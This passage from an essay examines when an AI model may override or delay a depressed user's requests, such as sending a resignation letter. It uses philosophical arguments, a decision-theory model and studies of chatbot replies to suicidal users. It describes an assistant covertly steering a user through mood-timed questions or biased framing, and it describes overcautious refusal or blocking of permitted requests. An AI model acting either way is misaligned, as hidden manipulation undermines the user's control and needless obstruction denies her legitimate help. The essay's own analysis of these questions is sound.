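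Interference can also wrong a person it benefits. LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarises the philosopher Jonathan Parry's argument that competent people have a right to control how others use their good, much as they control the use of their bodies and property.

In *Kantian paternalism and suicide intervention*, the philosopher Michael Cholbi would allow interference when something like a mental disorder distorts how a person pursues her own aims, but not when she simply makes a mistake. Outsiders often can't tell which has happened. When they can't, he recommends a modest step such as a warning, which she couldn't reasonably resent in either case. He thinks the case for doing more is stronger when the harm is severe, irreversible and imminent, as in suicide.

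In Cholbi's view, interference is supposed to serve the person's own aims, so his argument covers people who despair because their aims seem out of reach, but not those who despair because they no longer have any. It applies to Mara if she still wants to recover. If she has stopped caring about anything, a helper would need another justification, such as concern for her welfare whatever her aims.

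### What is a month's wait worth?

Suppose sending the letter is worth +10 to Mara if her wish to resign lasts, and −40 if it passes, because she can't get the job back. Waiting a month shows whether the wish lasts, but subtracts 2 from the value of whatever she then does. If the wish passes, she keeps the job, which counts as 0 before subtracting the 2 for waiting.

| | Wish lasts | Wish passes |
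|---|---|---|
| Send now | +10 | −40 |
| Wait a month, then decide | +8 | −2 |

Let $q$ be the chance that the wish passes. Sending now is worth $10(1-q) - 40q$, and waiting is worth $10(1-q) - 2$. Waiting is therefore better when $40q > 2$, or when $q$ is more than 5%. The +10 doesn't affect this threshold, because Mara gets it either way if her wish lasts.

Now suppose the job is making her pain worse, so that a month's delay costs 15. Waiting is then better only when $40q > 15$, and the threshold rises to 37.5%. (This assumes that she could make the job bearable once her mood lifted, perhaps by working fewer hours. If she couldn't, −40 would exaggerate the harm of resigning.)

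First, waiting is more worthwhile when a mistake is hard to reverse. If her employer would gladly take her back, so that the harm from a mistaken resignation was only 4, even the less harmful delay would be worthwhile only when $q$ was above 50%. This is a reason to treat the parts of her request differently: the assistant can cancel this week's physiotherapy and visits straight away, and ask about the later ones before cancelling them. When a life is at stake, the threshold is close to zero. An assistant should not help a user in despair to end their life, however settled the wish sounds, and should keep trying to connect them with people who can help.

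The second lesson is that waiting does harm when a person is already suffering. Someone who assumes that delay is harmless will recommend it almost every time, and the person will suffer for longer.

A month may also be too short to show whether a wish will pass. Suppose a wish that will eventually pass has only a one-in-four chance of passing in any given month. The thresholds are then four times as high, at 20% for the less burdensome delay and 150% for the more burdensome one. Waiting is never worthwhile in the second case.

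Even a delay that does little harm can last too long. An assistant that began with $q$ at 50% and recalculated each month would put off sending the letter five times, which would feel like a refusal to Mara. It should therefore agree on an end date with her at the start.

The calculation also counts wishes that pass because a person has simply changed her mind. Feinberg would not count these, because a change of mind alone isn't evidence that the original choice was distorted. There is some evidence of distortion when a wish passes because depression has lifted. The numbers should be Mara's own. If she looks at them and decides that another month at work is worse than the risk of regret, she has given the assistant a good reason to send the letter.

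### From asking to refusing

An assistant in doubt can respond in at least six ways, which differ in what Mara would lose if she meant what she said.

| Response | What the assistant might do | Cost to Mara if her wish is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Ask what would make her want to stay | A minute of her time |
| Offer information | Mention that she may be able to take sick leave and resign later | A minute of her time |
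| Delay | Schedule the letter for a date she can see and change | More time in the job |
| Involve someone | Contact the friend she chose for this purpose | Some privacy |
| Refuse | Tell her it won't send the letter | She has to send it herself |
| Steer | Mention only the colleagues who would miss her | Some control over the decision, without her knowledge |

Asking the user takes little effort, but chatbots seem to neglect it. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then turned down each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot suggested help at first. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending it through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. The chatbots urged the user to get help in 8,818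 replies, and asked what was stopping them in just 2% of those.

We can't judge how attentive a chatbot is by whether it keeps recommending help. The Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation, but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating it, but after the user changed the subject, it asked about safety in only 0.7% of replies. The chatbots that stopped recommending help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support, which is worrying when the user is already withdrawing from her friends. The simulated user never explained or softened a refusal, so the study can't show which approach would lead a real person to accept help. The results do suggest that developers have worked harder on the first recommendation than on the replies that follow it.

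A conversation that starts with a question can also end with the assistant judging what the user should do. In some of the conversations that *Who's in Charge?* classes as moderately disempowering, the AI repeatedly told users what they "should" do about careers, dating or spending, and the users kept asking for its approval. If Mara asks whether she is doing the right thing, her assistant can raise its concerns about the letter and then ask what matters most to her.

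Offering Mara information works best when there is something she doesn't know. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) proposes a similar procedure for AI systems that handle people's brain data. The system warns the user or suggests a less invasive option, then goes ahead if the user shows genuine understanding. For Mara, sick leave is a less drastic option. But she might understand it fully and still believe it is pointless, so a test of understanding would be less useful in her case.

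The assistant should involve another person only if Mara chose that person in advance, as people do in some self-binding directives. A message to her sister could reveal her depression to someone she never meant to tell, or give a controlling relative a say in her job. The assistant should tell Mara before it contacts anyone, even a friend she has chosen.

Refusing outright often doesn't work. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) warns that overly restrictive answers lead people to disengage or find a way around them, while uncritical compliance neglects a duty of care. If her assistant refused, Mara could paste the letter into an email herself, and she might not mention the next one to the assistant.

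### Steering her without saying so

An assistant could keep Mara in her job without refusing anything. It might bring up the letter only on her better afternoons, describe sick leave warmly and resignation coldly, or let the draft sink to the bottom of a list. If she would have regretted resigning, this could leave her better off.

Some influence is unavoidable, which is the best defence of covert steering. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and an assistant has to mention one option first. But the assistant can choose an order it would be willing to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a hidden influence limits someone's autonomy if, on discovering it, she would reject it and it would stop working. Mara might well accept "I put sick leave first because you can undo it", but she would probably be furious to learn that her assistant had been timing its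 questions to suit her mood.

Secrecy also prevents her from correcting the assistant's mistakes. If the assistant openly asks for a week's delay, she can reply that her manager is bullying her and that she has wanted to leave since before she was depressed. If it secretly steers her, she never learns that it had a concern she could have answered. Steering also leaves the assistant with worse evidence about what she wants, because she may have decided to stay only because it steered her.

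Influence can also work without secrecy. The Encyclopedia cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effect.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support users' control over their lives, deducts eight points for making an important decision for the user or pushing hard for one choice, and four for subtle steering such as biased framing. For someone in Mara's position, subtle steering should arguably carry the larger penalty, at least where the open pressure is only argument, because she can argue with an assistant that tells her plainly not to resign.

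### Objections to protecting people, and to not protecting them

Protective policies can insult the people they are meant to help. For *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 answers from six language models to questions such as whether to join colleagues for drinks. When the user mentioned being autistic, the models more often advised against social events, confrontation, new experiences and romance. Some of the 11 autistic people the researchers interviewed found this affirming, but others found it infantilising. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites research in which disabled people described AI explanations of ableism as "cold, calculated, and condescending".

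In *Legal Paternalism*, Feinberg (1971) also feared that adults treated as children will lose the ability to judge for themselves.

The best reply is to base the safeguard on the act instead of the diagnosis. An assistant could ask anyone who wants to resign at three in the morning whether to send the letter now or at nine. Waiting a few hours does so little harm that asking makes sense even when the person is unlikely to change their mind, so nobody has to mention depression. A month's delay is much harder to justify as a rule for everyone, and should require the person's agreement.

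Another objection is that a bad rule in a popular model affects millions of people at once, while a doctor who is too cautious affects only her own patients. The model's rule can also change with an update. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues tested two versions, the newer one was quicker to give up recommending help, and they couldn't say why. But scale also makes errors easier to measure. A developer could offer a short delay and count how many people withdraw their letters. If very few did, the delay would probably not be worth the trouble. The count would be imperfect, since some people might withdraw only because the delay had worn them down, but no single doctor could collect comparable data.

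Critics also suspect that companies present self-protection as care. Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, asks how anyone could know whether a system restricts people in their own interest or in its developer's. He quotes a critic who thinks that systems designed to avoid harm no matter what treat voluntary risk-taking as illegitimate.

Nepal and colleagues' results fit this suspicion, because a chatbot that names a helpline and asks nothing further has done what the company's lawyers would want. They don't prove it, since poor training could produce the same replies. A company can also have a selfish reason for a good safeguard, so it is more useful to check whether the safeguard responds to what the user says. If Mara explains why she wants to leave and gets the same warning again, the safeguard isn't doing much for her.

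Permissive policies have the opposite fault, because they can let an assistant quickly carry out decisions made in despair. An assistant can contact Mara's manager, the clinic and each of her friends in seconds. If she had to do it all herself, she might run out of energy halfway, or the clinic's receptionist might ask if she was all right.

A defender of permissive policies can reply that nobody designed these obstacles to protect Mara, and that they are hardest on people who are ill. A healthy colleague can send a rash letter whenever she likes, but someone whose hands hurt may need the assistant to type it. This is a strong reason to act promptly on Mara's requests about the climbing gear and the operation. It is a weaker reason to send her resignation promptly, since a considerate human secretary would also ask before sending such a letter.

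### What a doctor has that an assistant lacks

Doctors sometimes override patients, but their power to do so depends on more than skill, so capability alone would not give an assistant the same power.

A doctor can examine the patient. Michael Kühler, who has written about paternalism in health apps, doubts that an app could check whether its users are autonomous enough. Hofmann replies that an AI system could give people information suited to them and check that they have understood it. This answers only part of Kühler's doubt, because Mara's understanding is probably fine. Her assistant has some evidence that her doctor lacks, including months of messages and cancelled appointments, but it can't arrange blood tests or easily find out whether a new painkiller is clouding her thinking.

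The law also lets doctors treat some patients against their will, but no comparable rule lets an assistant run an adult's life. The assistant can block Mara's letter only because she gave it access to her email so that it would do what she asked.

If a doctor abuses her authority, the patient knows whom to blame, and a regulator can stop her from practising. Hofmann points out that algorithmic paternalism seems to have no "pater", no one to question or hold to account. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) argues that AI companies are morally responsible when the use of their chatbots leads to harm, because they can monitor users and keep some control after release. That seems right, but companies should also be responsible when their assistants obstruct users needlessly, because a company that answers only for what its assistant allows has a strong incentive to make it too protective.

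Finally, patients can appeal. Ms B and the man in Broadmoor both took their hospitals to court and won. Mara has no tribunal to appeal to if her assistant holds back a letter. She can switch to another assistant or send the letter herself, which is quicker than a court case, but a severely depressed person may not manage either.

The assistant needs none of these powers to ask questions, give information or agree on a delay. If Mara won't accept a delay and the assistant still can't tell whether she is deciding out of despair, it can give her the finished letter, explain why it would rather not send it, and let her send it herself. If pain or disability prevents her from sending it without help, the assistant should send it when she confirms that she wants it sent, because otherwise its reluctance would block her decision.
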